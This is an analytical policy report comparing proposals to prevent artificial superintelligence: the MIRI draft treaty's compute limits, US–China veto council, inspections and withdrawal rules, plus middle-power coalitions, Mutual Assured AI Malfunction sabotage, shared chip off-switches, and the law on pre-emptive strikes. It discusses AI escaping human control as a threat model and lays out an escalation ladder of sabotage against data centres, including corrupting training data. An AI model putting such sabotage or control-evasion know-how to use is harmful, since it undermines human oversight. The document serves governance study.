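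Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, believe the draft would be technically sufficient to forestall ASI if governments adopted it now, but they say that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. In its *Summary*, MIRI expects governments to build up to the agreement in stages, starting with steps such as secure communication between American and Chinese officials. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles one of these steps.

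### The limits on training

The draft defines ASI as AI so superior to humans at cognitive tasks that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so the draft limits the computation used in training, measured in FLOP. Developers could train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without oversight. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need prior approval and could use only methods on an approved list. Above 10²⁴, the draft bans training, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

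A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and released many of them for anyone to download. An agreement could not recall those copies, but it could stop people from improving them much. The draft agreement is very deep in Downs and colleagues' sense, because companies could no longer train models as large as those they already have.

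The limits would be hard to enforce if anyone could own enough chips to exceed them in private. Parties would therefore have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be too slow to do much.

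Better training methods would make these limits less effective over time. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a permitted training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would in two years produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips.

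Unauthorised development that exceeds the training limits would count as an attempt to build ASI, whatever the developer claimed to be doing. This avoids some of the trouble over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which American officials interpreted permissively. The research restrictions are more open to argument, because they cover work that would "materially advance toward ASI", and researchers would often disagree about which work does.

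### Two members with a veto each

Article III creates an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The Council would make all its "proactive" decisions by consensus. It would appoint a director-general to lead a Coalition Technical Body, which would run the monitoring and update the technical rules. Each Council member could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

Other countries could join the agreement but would have no vote. They could suggest amendments, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council's members agreed on it. If India joined, for example, it might have to obey a stricter limit that it had opposed. A party to the Montreal Protocol might also have to obey an adjustment it opposed, but it would have had a vote.

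A council of two can reach consensus much more easily than a large one. If each member agrees to act with probability 0.95, as in the earlier example, both will agree 90 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for twelve members. With a two-member Council, a violator outside it would face an expected loss of about 144, more than its gain of 100. If the violator sits on the Council, the chance of a collective decision is zero. The draft leaves open whether other powers would join the Council. Each one that did would make decisions less likely and would be able to block action against itself.

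### Why the default matters

A veto preserves the default, so its effect on safety depends on what the agreement sets as the default. Under the draft, a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP cannot start without written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. Either government can therefore stop a run that worries it without first proving that anything is wrong. It could also abuse this power to hold back a commercial rival, although the rival's government could do the same in return.

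The default works the other way when the rules need tightening quickly. Suppose a researcher finds a method that cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of ten. The director-general could immediately lower the main limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. A government whose companies were best placed to use the new method would have a reason to withhold approval.

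| Decision | If either government refuses | Refusal favours |
|---|---|---|
| Start a monitored training run | The run does not start | Caution |
| Relax the training limits | The limits stay | Caution |
| Sell chipmaking equipment to another party | The sale does not go ahead | Caution |
| Keep an emergency tightening after 30 days | The old limits return | Laxity |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | Inspectors stay out | Laxity |
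| Declare that a party has broken the rules | The Council makes no finding | Laxity |

Reversed consensus would fix the problem with emergency limits by keeping each limit in force until both governments vote to end it. Suppose one government supports a tighter limit with probability 0.95 and the other, which has more to lose, with probability 0.5. The tighter limit would survive about 48 percent of the time under the draft and about 98 percent of the time under reversed consensus. The drawback is that if an overcautious director-general imposed a limit, one government alone could keep it in place for years. The drafters worry about overzealous restrictions too, but a mistaken limit on training is much easier to undo than a mistaken release of ASI.

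The draft is also weaker once a run has begun. The technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying abilities, but Article III lets each Council member veto the technical body's decisions and makes no exception for a pause. Read literally, the article lets the American government overrule a pause at an American company, and the Chinese government overrule one at a Chinese company. This may be unintended, and adding one sentence to the draft could prevent it.

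### Blocking an inspection of oneself

A Council member could block an inspection of its own territory. Article III lets the Council approve challenge inspections, which parties can request at suspected sites, and Article X requires consensus for each one. Neither article excludes the accused member from the decision. The drafters say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention the accused state cannot vote.

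Even after the Council approved an inspection, the inspected state would have some control. The individual inspectors would need its approval, and it could limit their visits to 20 a year. But it would have to let them in within 24 hours, and officials from another party could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. A country outside the Council would have no vote on whether the inspection took place.

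The veto matters more for hidden chips than for declared data centres, where monitoring is continuous and needs no separate vote. The drafters think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s from its size and power use, but are unsure about one with 1,000. Both governments promise not to obstruct each other's satellites and other surveillance. Parties must also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, because whistleblowers might be the best chance of finding a smaller site.

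Refusing an inspection would look suspicious, but how suspicious depends on how often innocent governments refuse. Suppose China thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an American base contains a secret AI project, and that a guilty government would always refuse entry. If an innocent government would refuse 40 percent of the time to protect military secrets, a refusal raises China's estimate only to 52 percent. If it would refuse only 10 percent of the time, the estimate rises to 81 percent. Inspection methods that protect unrelated secrets would give innocent governments less reason to refuse, so a refusal would be stronger evidence of guilt, even if governments could still veto inspections.

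Removing the accused member's vote would leave its rival as the only judge. A fixed quota of inspections could make this tolerable, since each side would have the same right and could use it only a limited number of times. Under START, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's declared weapons sites by right, without a vote each time. An AI agreement would have to extend that right to undeclared sites, which governments would find harder to accept.

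### What parties must do and what they may do

Article XI covers disputes, and Article XII covers what the draft calls protective actions. They place firm duties on a party that receives a complaint or attacks another country's AI facilities, but make most of the response optional.

| Step | Status | Who decides or acts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain within five days | Duty | The accused party |
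| Find a violation, then order more monitoring or the surrender of chips | Permission | The Council, by consensus |
| Call for sanctions or recommend protective actions | Permission | The Council, by consensus |
| Apply sanctions | Permission | Each party |
| Sabotage, seize or destroy AI facilities | Permission | Any party with credible evidence |
| Limit civilian harm, publish reasons and stop when the threat ends | Duty | The party that attacks |
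| Refrain from reprisals against a justified attack | Duty | All parties |
| Review each attack | Duty | The Council |

The draft does not specify which decisions count as "proactive", so a lawyer might argue that finding a violation is reactive and does not need consensus. With two members, this would make no difference, because a majority would still require both.

The Council could recommend sanctions but not require them. Article I requires parties to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against ASI development in countries outside the agreement. A government could comply by not interfering, and MIRI confirms that the draft does not oblige parties to enforce the ban on outsiders.

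Article XII lets a party act without a vote. If the party has credible evidence that another state or group is developing ASI in breach of the limits, or is about to do so, it may use cyberattacks or military force in proportion to the threat. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft bases this right on self-defence under the UN Charter, though lawyers would dispute whether self-defence allows an attack so early.

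The drafters wrote this down because they think a clear threat deters better than an implied one. MIRI points out that states attacked what they saw as threats long before any modern treaty. The text adds some restraints, including a ban on annexing territory and a requirement to say publicly what would end the attack. But the attacking government judges its own evidence, and it might want to destroy a rival's computing industry for other reasons. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could also veto a finding that its attack was disproportionate.

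The ban on reprisals appears to apply even to the country under attack. No government could safely count on a nuclear-armed rival to accept a missile strike on one of its data centres as lawful treaty enforcement.

### An invented breach

Suppose the American government secretly keeps the equivalent of 8,000 H100s at a military base and starts a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the main limit. At the speeds the drafters assume, the run would pass that limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and a half and finish in 146 days. The procedure would be the same if China were the violator.

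On day 30, an engineer at the base reports the run to the technical body, which must protect the engineer's identity but pass everything else it learns to both governments. Washington therefore receives the accusation at the same time as Beijing and can start moving equipment or looking for the source.

China complains that day. The United States has until day 35 to explain, and claims that the base is running a weather model. China then requests a challenge inspection, which the United States blocks. China asks the Council to find a violation, and the United States blocks this too. The collective procedure could be over by day 40, with more than 100 days of training left.

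China could then restrict trade, or appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has another veto. It could also order its inspectors to withhold approval from every monitored training run in America. Withholding approval is probably the most useful penalty in the agreement, because it needs no vote and the United States has no legal way around it. But it would mainly hurt companies training medium-sized models, and a government that expected to have ASI within months might not care.

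After that, China's remaining option under the draft would be to sabotage or bomb the base. A cyberattack would carry less risk of war, but a secret military computer might not be connected to the internet. China might reasonably decide to start its own secret run instead, which would create the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

If the chips were in Brazil instead, Washington and Beijing could agree to inspect the site on day 35 and have inspectors there on day 36. If they found the run, the Council could order Brazil to surrender the chips, and both powers could threaten sanctions to make it comply.

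### What the consensus rule buys

The obvious defence of the rule is that neither the United States nor China would join an agreement in which others could outvote it. If either stayed out, one of the two leading AI developers would be free to continue. The UN's founders accepted the great powers' veto for much the same reason. The drafters also assume that both governments would want to verify compliance themselves anyway.

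Abecassis, a co-author, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and points to former rivals that joined forces against an urgent common threat. The comparison works when a country outside the agreement tries to build ASI. It works less well when a Council member breaches the agreement, because the danger then comes from inside the coalition. In that case the agreement is a system of collective security, and the accused state is one of the two members that decide how to respond.

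Whether this would make the agreement fail depends on why a government might cheat. A government that thinks ASI would kill its own citizens gains nothing by building it, but may still race to do so if it suspects that its rival is racing. The draft could help two such governments a great deal, because monitored chips, inspectors at every large run and advance notice of chip transfers would give each good evidence that the other was not racing. The agreement could then work without either government having to punish the other.

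A government that believes it could control ASI, however, might expect a decisive military advantage, which no trade penalty could outweigh. If it were wrong, there might be nobody left to punish it. The drafters expect leaders to sign only once they understand the danger, but those leaders may not be in office ten years later. The drafters also accept that force must remain available against governments that wrongly think ASI would benefit them. The threat of force against the United States or China is the least believable part of the draft.

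### Leaving the agreement

The draft has no end date. Under Article XV, a party may withdraw on the same grounds as under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it must give 12 months' notice rather than the NPT's three. During that year it must hand over or disable its covered chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After withdrawing, it could still face protective actions if it tried to build ASI.

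A departing government's duty to disarm closes a gap that let North Korea leave the nuclear treaty with its reactor and plutonium. It also creates a problem, because a government that wants to build ASI has little reason to give notice and surrender the equipment it needs. It would do better to cheat in secret, or to announce its departure and keep the chips. The duty therefore mainly affects governments that leave for other reasons, or that fear an attack if they refuse.

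The drafters considered ways to make disarmament depend less on the departing state. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either side permanently shut down the other's chips. Alternatively, manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. A refusal to renew would then stop the chips, so these devices would move the default towards caution. They would also let a hostile government switch off much of another country's AI industry, and the draft leaves them out.

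In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studies how such an agreement should end and recommends a much looser one. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a party could leave earlier with four months' notice.

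The notice period is based on how fast a competitor could build a data centre. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit and is starting to build a facility for them. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre was expected to take 12 months to build, while the fastest expansion of a frontier facility so far took about four. With a four-month notice period, members could therefore be free of the limit by the time the outsider was ready to train. In a sample of 86 international agreements that Finke cites, about 28 percent had notice periods of four months or less.

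The withdrawal periods differ because Finke's four months is meant to protect a member from an outsider that catches up, while the MIRI draft's 12 months is meant to protect the remaining members from a member that leaves. Under the MIRI draft, an outsider that spent four months building could then train for eight more before a departing member was free to respond. The drafters would answer that other states should stop the outsider by denying it chips or destroying them. Finke assumes they may be unable to stop it, and says the withdrawal clause would be unnecessary if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

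Finke's short notice period offers little protection against a member that already has large data centres. At the speeds assumed in the MIRI draft, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under two weeks. The other members would have four months to persuade the departing government to stay, but very little time once the notice expired. The MIRI draft handles this better on paper because the chips would be gone by then.

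Because the two agreements differ in duration, a refusal to agree also has different effects. In the MIRI draft, the ban continues until the Council agrees to relax it, so either government could prolong it indefinitely. Finke's agreement appears to lapse if the parties can agree on neither new conditions nor an extension. That may attract governments that would not accept an open-ended ban. But a government or company that wanted to resume development could wait for the agreement to expire, and Finke warns that developers would use that time to prepare. Five to seven years might also be too short, since nobody knows how long it will take to make ASI safe.

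Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specifies what achievement would end it. The MIRI drafters suggest some conditions for ending the ban, such as several years of successful safety research, but do not write them into the agreement. Vague conditions make it easy for governments to claim success if they want to end the ban, or to refuse to end it if they want to keep it.

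### A pause ordered by safety institutes

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, would allow large training runs under supervision. Developers above a computing threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Governments might find this easier to accept than a ban, because they would give up large models only if the institutes found a danger.

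The MIRI draft prohibits the largest training runs before anyone knows whether they are dangerous, while the Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies on the institutes' tests to give a warning before developers train a dangerous model. The MIRI drafters object to waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities. Once such a model exists, governments would also have to control everyone who runs it.

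It also depends on how the institutes vote. Suppose ten institutes each recognise a dangerous system 95 percent of the time and wrongly condemn a safe one 5 percent of the time. Requiring all ten to agree on a pause would stop only 60 percent of dangerous systems, while letting any one of them order a pause would stop 40 percent of safe ones. A simple majority would get nearly every case right if the institutes judged independently. But institutes that use the same tests would tend to miss the same dangers, and one that answers to a government might hesitate to condemn that country's leading company.

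Under a majority vote, the developer's own country could not veto a pause, as it could under the MIRI draft. But an institute would have to rely on the government where the company operates to cut off the company's electricity or send police into a data centre. If that government ignored the order to pause, the other countries would face much the same choice as China did in the hypothetical breach.

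## Proposals to deter states outside an AI agreement

The MIRI draft depends on the consent of the United States and China. Other proposals address what governments could do if one or both refused to join and kept building more powerful AI. Under a proposed agreement among middle powers, countries with large economies but little chance of leading in AI would jointly penalise whoever raced ahead. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies, without a treaty, on rival states sabotaging each other's most dangerous projects. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would add an international organisation that controls most of the computing power.

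### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

The middle-power agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. They would also press non-members to accept inspections and limits on AI development. The drafters suggest using parts of the MIRI draft for these inspections and limits.

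The agreement lists red lines for AI research and sets in advance how members would respond if each were crossed. The responses escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. All members would act at the same time, so an outsider would know what to expect and any retaliation would fall on the whole group. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

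A government would therefore consent once, on joining, instead of each time a penalty came up. This should raise two terms in the deterrence condition, the chance of a collective decision and the share of members who act, to nearly one. But the drafters' summary leaves open who would decide that a state had crossed a red line, whether a member could refuse to act, and how a member could leave. The League Covenant also prescribed an immediate break in trade, but members later agreed that each could judge for itself whether a breach had occurred. Whether a research programme crossed a red line would be much easier to dispute than whether the invasion of Ethiopia breached the Covenant.

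Military action would still depend on consent, because the agreement permits members to use force but does not appear to require it. Members commit in advance only to trade and other economic penalties.

The drafters expect the coalition to grow in the way Barrett described for the Montreal Protocol, with each new member raising the economic cost of staying out. If one superpower joined, the other would be economically isolated from most of the world. They stress that this has to happen early, because they think a superpower that has automated much of its AI research and believes ASI is close may accept enormous temporary losses rather than stop.

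### The smallest coalition that would qualify

The European Union and India, with roughly 21 percent of world GDP and 23 percent of world population, could bring the agreement into force by themselves. It would be much harder without India, which gives India great influence over whether the agreement takes effect. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 30 percent of GDP but only 9 percent of population, so they would need several countries the size of Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil to join. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds that India, South Korea and Singapore prefer to delay, hedge and align selectively on AI, which is close to the opposite of committing in advance.

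Suppose the EU and India joined and the United States kept building. The EU and India account for roughly a fifth of American trade in goods. If a worldwide embargo would cost the United States 200, the penalty in the earlier numerical example, losing all trade with these two would cost it about 40, well below the gain of 100. Meeting the threshold is enough to start a coalition, but a coalition of that size probably could not deter a superpower through trade alone.

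Control of a scarce product could make up for some of this. MIRI argues that an agreement can work without worldwide membership if the coalition controls advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. The EU and India would control little of any of these. American companies design most AI chips, factories in Taiwan make them, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. The EU could stop the Dutch company ASML from selling or servicing its chip-printing machines, but the ban would take effect slowly because existing factories could keep running until they needed repairs or new equipment.

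Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would therefore strengthen the coalition much more than their GDP suggests. All three rely on American military protection. Japan and South Korea were founding signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains, while Taiwan and the Netherlands took part only as guests, according to CEPA. In earlier work, the middle-power drafters expected superpowers to build domestic chip supply chains within a few years, after which this leverage would shrink.

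Retaliation would probably hurt members sooner than the embargo would hurt the United States, which buys about a fifth of the EU's goods exports and whose companies run most of Europe's cloud computing. Brookings reports that in June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A coalition that had already banned American AI services would be less vulnerable to such an order, but only because it would already have given up many of the same services.

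China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths. It supplies about 90 percent of the world's processed rare earths and rare-earth magnets, which chipmakers and many other manufacturers need, and it imposed such restrictions in response to American chip controls (Fortune, 2025).

The EU also has a consensus problem. Its 27 governments must agree unanimously on foreign-policy sanctions. If each agreed independently with probability 0.95, all 27 would agree only 25 percent of the time. They have agreed much more often on sanctions against Russia, through long bargaining and concessions to reluctant members. The EU can adopt ordinary trade measures by a weighted majority, so the AI agreement would be more reliable if its penalties were trade measures of this kind.

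### Pressing members one at a time

A critic of the proposal objected that the United States has many ways to pressure individual countries, so it could make early defection attractive even if members had promised to share the costs of retaliation. One of the drafters accepted the point, said they had not had time to address it in the first version, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect.

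Suppose ten equal members can each impose a penalty of 12 on a superpower that would gain 100 by building ASI. Together they can impose 120, which is enough to deter it. If two leave, the remaining eight can impose only 96, which is too little. The superpower therefore needs to get only two members to leave, rather than break up the whole coalition.

Suppose the agreement has ten members. The superpower imposes a penalty of 5 on each country that stays, and each remaining member imposes a penalty of 1 on any country that leaves. No member would leave alone, because it would avoid a penalty of 5 but incur penalties totaling 9. But if six left together, each would incur only 4 from the remaining members and would be better off leaving. The superpower could also threaten a single country with a penalty of 10, which is more than the 9 it would lose by leaving. The other nine could prevent its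 departure by compensating it for the full 10, at a little over 1 each, but it would have to trust them to keep paying after the superpower turned to the next country.

The drafter's more basic answer was that the coalition needs leaders who really believe ASI could kill everyone or leave one or two countries permanently in control. American pressure could easily overcome weaker motives, but a trade concession offers little to a leader who expects even a successful American ASI project to end their country's independence. This answer is reasonable as long as such leaders hold office. Elections could replace them, and in the example above, only two governments would have to change their minds.

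Middle powers have other reasons to cooperate. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to act together or risk being "on the menu". But Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that American tariff threats had left governments with little time to plan future trade arrangements. Even governments that resent the existing tariffs would be hard to persuade to join an agreement that invited more.

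Forethought recommends nearly the opposite strategy, advising middle powers to help the United States and use its need for them as leverage. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence but considers it unclear whether the United States would beat China. The drafters of the middle-power agreement call a similar strategy "Vassal's Wager" and object that a country which helped its patron win would have no recourse if the patron later violated its sovereignty. Forethought's strategy requires fewer sacrifices at the start, but it depends on the United States keeping its promises after it no longer needs its partners.

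### Sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a form of deterrence already exists without any coalition. In their view, a rival's race to superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether the rival succeeded or lost control of the result, so a state that saw this coming would try to disable the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

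One proposal describes a ladder of possible actions. A state would begin with espionage, for example by breaking into researchers' phones or workplace messages. It could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply would come next, followed by missile strikes on the data centre or its power plant. Finally, the state could attack many data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

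Hendrycks and colleagues think data centres are too exposed for their owners to prevent every kind of attack. No existing defence can reliably protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does not require consensus and cannot be vetoed, because a single capable rival can act alone. It also works mainly by denial, since successful sabotage stops or delays the targeted AI project.

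Hendrycks and colleagues write that the arrangement needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, only a shared recognition of the situation. But to keep it stable, they want rivals to make clear how they would escalate, avoid hardening their data centres, place them far from cities and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They also suggest jointly controlled off-switches. Agreeing on all this would mean negotiating much of an arms-control agreement, though each rival would keep the right to act alone.

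MAIM's proponents are sceptical of a moratorium partly because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban, and they expect states to break a treaty not backed by the threat of force. Scher and colleagues accept part of this argument by allowing protective actions under Article XII of the MIRI draft. But the draft is meant to give governments evidence of compliance before they consider an attack, while MAIM starts from states' vulnerability to sabotage and uses that threat to obtain transparency.

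### Shared control of computing power

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy combines MAIM with an international organisation that would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips into a few monitored sites. The organisation would develop AI there under close supervision and share the resulting technology with its members. Its executive would resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under a common authority in 1952.

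Members would also hold remote off-switches for the chips. In the strategy's illustrative example, about 30 percent of members could use them together, so that a project's allies could not protect it. With twenty members, six would be enough. If each member had only a 0.5 probability of voting to stop a dangerous project, independently of the others, they would stop it 98 percent of the time. The low threshold also makes false alarms more likely. If rivalry or poor evidence gave each member a 0.2 probability of voting against a harmless project, they would shut it down 20 percent of the time.

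If the switches failed, or a state kept chips outside the system, any country with the means could attack the facility. The arrangements compare as follows:

| Proposal | Who decides that action is needed | Who acts | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-power agreement | Not settled, though red lines and penalties are fixed in advance | All members together | No opt-out described for trade penalties, but force is voluntary |
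| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Each rival for itself | Any rival able to sabotage the project | Every state |
| Multi-Sovereign strategy | The organisation, a minority of members or a single state | The same | A majority cannot stop a large enough minority |

The shared switches would work only if the United States and China gave up control of most of their advanced chips. To bring this about, the strategy calls for France, Britain and other European states to warn that they might intervene against AI development outside a cooperative framework, with measures ranging from trade restrictions to missile strikes on data centres. It argues that a strike need not provoke nuclear retaliation, citing Ukraine's strikes inside Russia, which have not done so.

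That comparison offers little reassurance, because Russia had already invaded Ukraine, whereas a European missile attack on the United States would start a war with the country that guarantees Europe's defence. The middle-power drafters' earlier work was less hopeful about such threats. It argued that deterrence would be very shaky because a smaller power's nuclear red lines would be hazy and leave no room for gradual escalation. The Multi-Sovereign strategy also concedes some uncertainty about whether it would do more good than harm.

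### Where threats of sabotage may fail

Progress towards ASI may consist of many small steps, none of which seems worth a war, whereas a nuclear strike is unmistakable. The same data centre can be used to train a dangerous model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining escalation thresholds among the open-ended problems that technical work alone cannot solve. A precise limit would let a state stop just short of it. The Multi-Sovereign strategy favours a vague limit because it leaves governments room to judge each case, but this makes it harder for a rival to know how to avoid an attack.

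A hidden project might escape sabotage. The Multi-Sovereign strategy estimates that better methods make a fixed stock of chips roughly ten times more effective each year. At that rate, work that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in two years, and the MIRI drafters are not sure intelligence agencies could find that few. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expects that in the long run, better algorithms will let developers build ASI on widely available hardware. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also questions whether rivals would notice a dangerous project in time. Spies inside companies could help them notice as long as the work needs large teams.

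Sabotage could also start the kind of conflict it is meant to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race, because a state that expects a rival to dominate it has a reason to attack first. An attack on a power plant near a data centre might look like the start of a wider war, especially if the plant also supplied a military base. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer cyberattacks that leave few traces, which lower this risk. But a government that blames a failed training run on faulty software learns nothing about its rival's red lines, so covert sabotage may stop one model without deterring the government from training the next.

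Rivals may also doubt that restraint will be rewarded. Suppose a state expects a 60 percent chance of sabotage if it crosses a red line and a 40 percent chance if it does not, because its rival finds covert attacks easy and useful either way. Holding back then reduces the risk by only 20 percentage points. Iran faced a similar problem when the United States restored sanctions despite Iran's compliance with the nuclear deal. Inspections would help only if a favourable report protected the state from attack.

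### When the prize outweighs the penalty

All these proposals have to deal with the possibility that ASI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. A state that expects this advantage may think it only has to endure sanctions until it has built ASI, and can then force other states to lift them.

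Suppose a coalition could impose penalties of 20 a month on a state whose project needs ten months, or 200 in total. The state believes that it has a 60 percent chance of finishing and that success would be worth 1,000. The table shows how the state's expected gain changes with its beliefs, leaving aside any penalties after the ten months.

| What the state believes | Expected gain | Would a cost of 200 deter it? |
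|---|---|---|
| Success would certainly bring a decisive advantage | 600 | No |
| The same, but sabotage cuts the chance of finishing to 10% | 100 | Yes |
| Success has a 25% chance of bringing a decisive advantage, and is otherwise worth nothing | 150 | Yes |
| Success would bring a decisive advantage, but with a 20% chance of losing control, at a loss of 3,000 | 120 | Yes |

A coalition that relied on sanctions alone would have to triple them to match the gain in the first row. Cutting the state's chance of success can work better. Sabotage or a lack of chips may also stop a state that miscalculates and starts anyway, while a penalty leaves it free to finish. MIRI's *The Coalition* draws a related distinction between coalitions, which aim to defeat a threat, and defence pacts, which aim to deter one.

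Denial can also fail to deter a state. If success were worth 10,000 to the state, a 10 percent chance of it would still have an expected value of 1,000, and it might keep trying. The value the state places on success therefore matters as much as the coalition's strength.

Winning an AI race may be worth much less than advocates of racing assume. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. According to Delaney, nuclear deterrence makes a decisive advantage less likely. A rival whose submarines stay hidden could still destroy the winner's cities, though Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI might eventually locate such submarines. The Multi-Sovereign strategy guesses that eroding a nuclear deterrent would take more than three to five years after human-level AI arrives. Sanctions could keep hurting the leading state during that time.

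A government that fears losing control of ASI may race to build it only because it distrusts its rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that enforcement would rarely be necessary in that case.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the case for racing with a game in which each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Racing is the better choice whatever the other state does. If the danger of losing control reduced the reward for racing alone from 4 to 1, a state would do better to hold back when it thought its rival was more than 50 percent likely to hold back too. Inspections like those in the MIRI draft could give it that confidence.

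The argument about trust depends on leaders sharing this view of the danger. A leader who thinks the lab's safety methods will work may still value racing alone at 4, and inspecting the rival would not change that. Doubt about a decisive advantage makes a leading state easier to deter, but it also gives other states less reason to accept the costs of an embargo or the risks of sabotage. The threats in all three proposals are most believable if the advantage seems large enough to frighten rivals but too uncertain for the leading state to risk everything on it.

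### The law on striking first

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers read this literally and accept force only after an attack has begun. Others also accept force against an imminent attack. They usually cite the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who said of the 1837 British raid on the American steamer *Caroline* that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

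A more permissive view holds that whether a threat is imminent depends partly on the opportunity to stop it. The United States argued in 2002 that states had to adapt the concept of an imminent threat to account for weapons of mass destruction, and Britain's attorney general said in 2017 that one relevant factor was whether there would be another chance to act. On this view, a government might lawfully destroy a data centre shortly before its operators completed an ASI, even though nobody was about to launch an attack, because the government could do nothing afterwards.

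Most precedents are against a broad right to use force in self-defense before an attack is imminent. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it said it was preventing a future nuclear attack, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the UN Charter. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general accepted force against an imminent attack, but said that states should take more distant dangers to the Security Council. The United States claimed self-defense under Article 51 of the Charter for its strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Many lawyers rejected the claim, but the Council took no action, so a government planning a strike could reasonably expect legal criticism but no UN penalty.

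A strike on ASI is even harder to justify as self-defence than a strike on a nuclear reactor. If the fear is that a rival will use ASI to attack, the state striking first has to predict both what the system could do and what its owner would order. If the fear is an accident, there may be no armed attack to defend against. International law has a separate defence of necessity for a state that breaks an obligation in order to avert a grave and imminent peril, but lawyers generally agree that it cannot excuse aggression.

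Members of the middle-power agreement would recognise extremely dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack. This would show what they believe the law should be, and a new rule might develop if enough other states agreed. But a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined it, and members' duties under the UN Charter take priority over their other agreements. The United States or China could therefore reject the definition, and either could veto a Security Council resolution authorising force.

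Members might have a stronger case for using force against one another. The African Union's founding treaty lets the organisation intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Members of an AI agreement could similarly consent in advance to the destruction of illegal data centres. Lawyers would still dispute whether a government could withdraw that consent when it expected an attack.

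The law is less clear on sabotage that causes no physical damage. Many governments judge a cyber operation by its effects, so wrecking a cooling plant could count as a use of force, while slowing a training run probably would not. Slowing the run might still violate the other state's sovereignty. International law allows otherwise illegal countermeasures against a state that has broken an obligation. But a state outside an AI agreement may have no obligation to stop training, in which case its rivals would have no breach to justify countermeasures.
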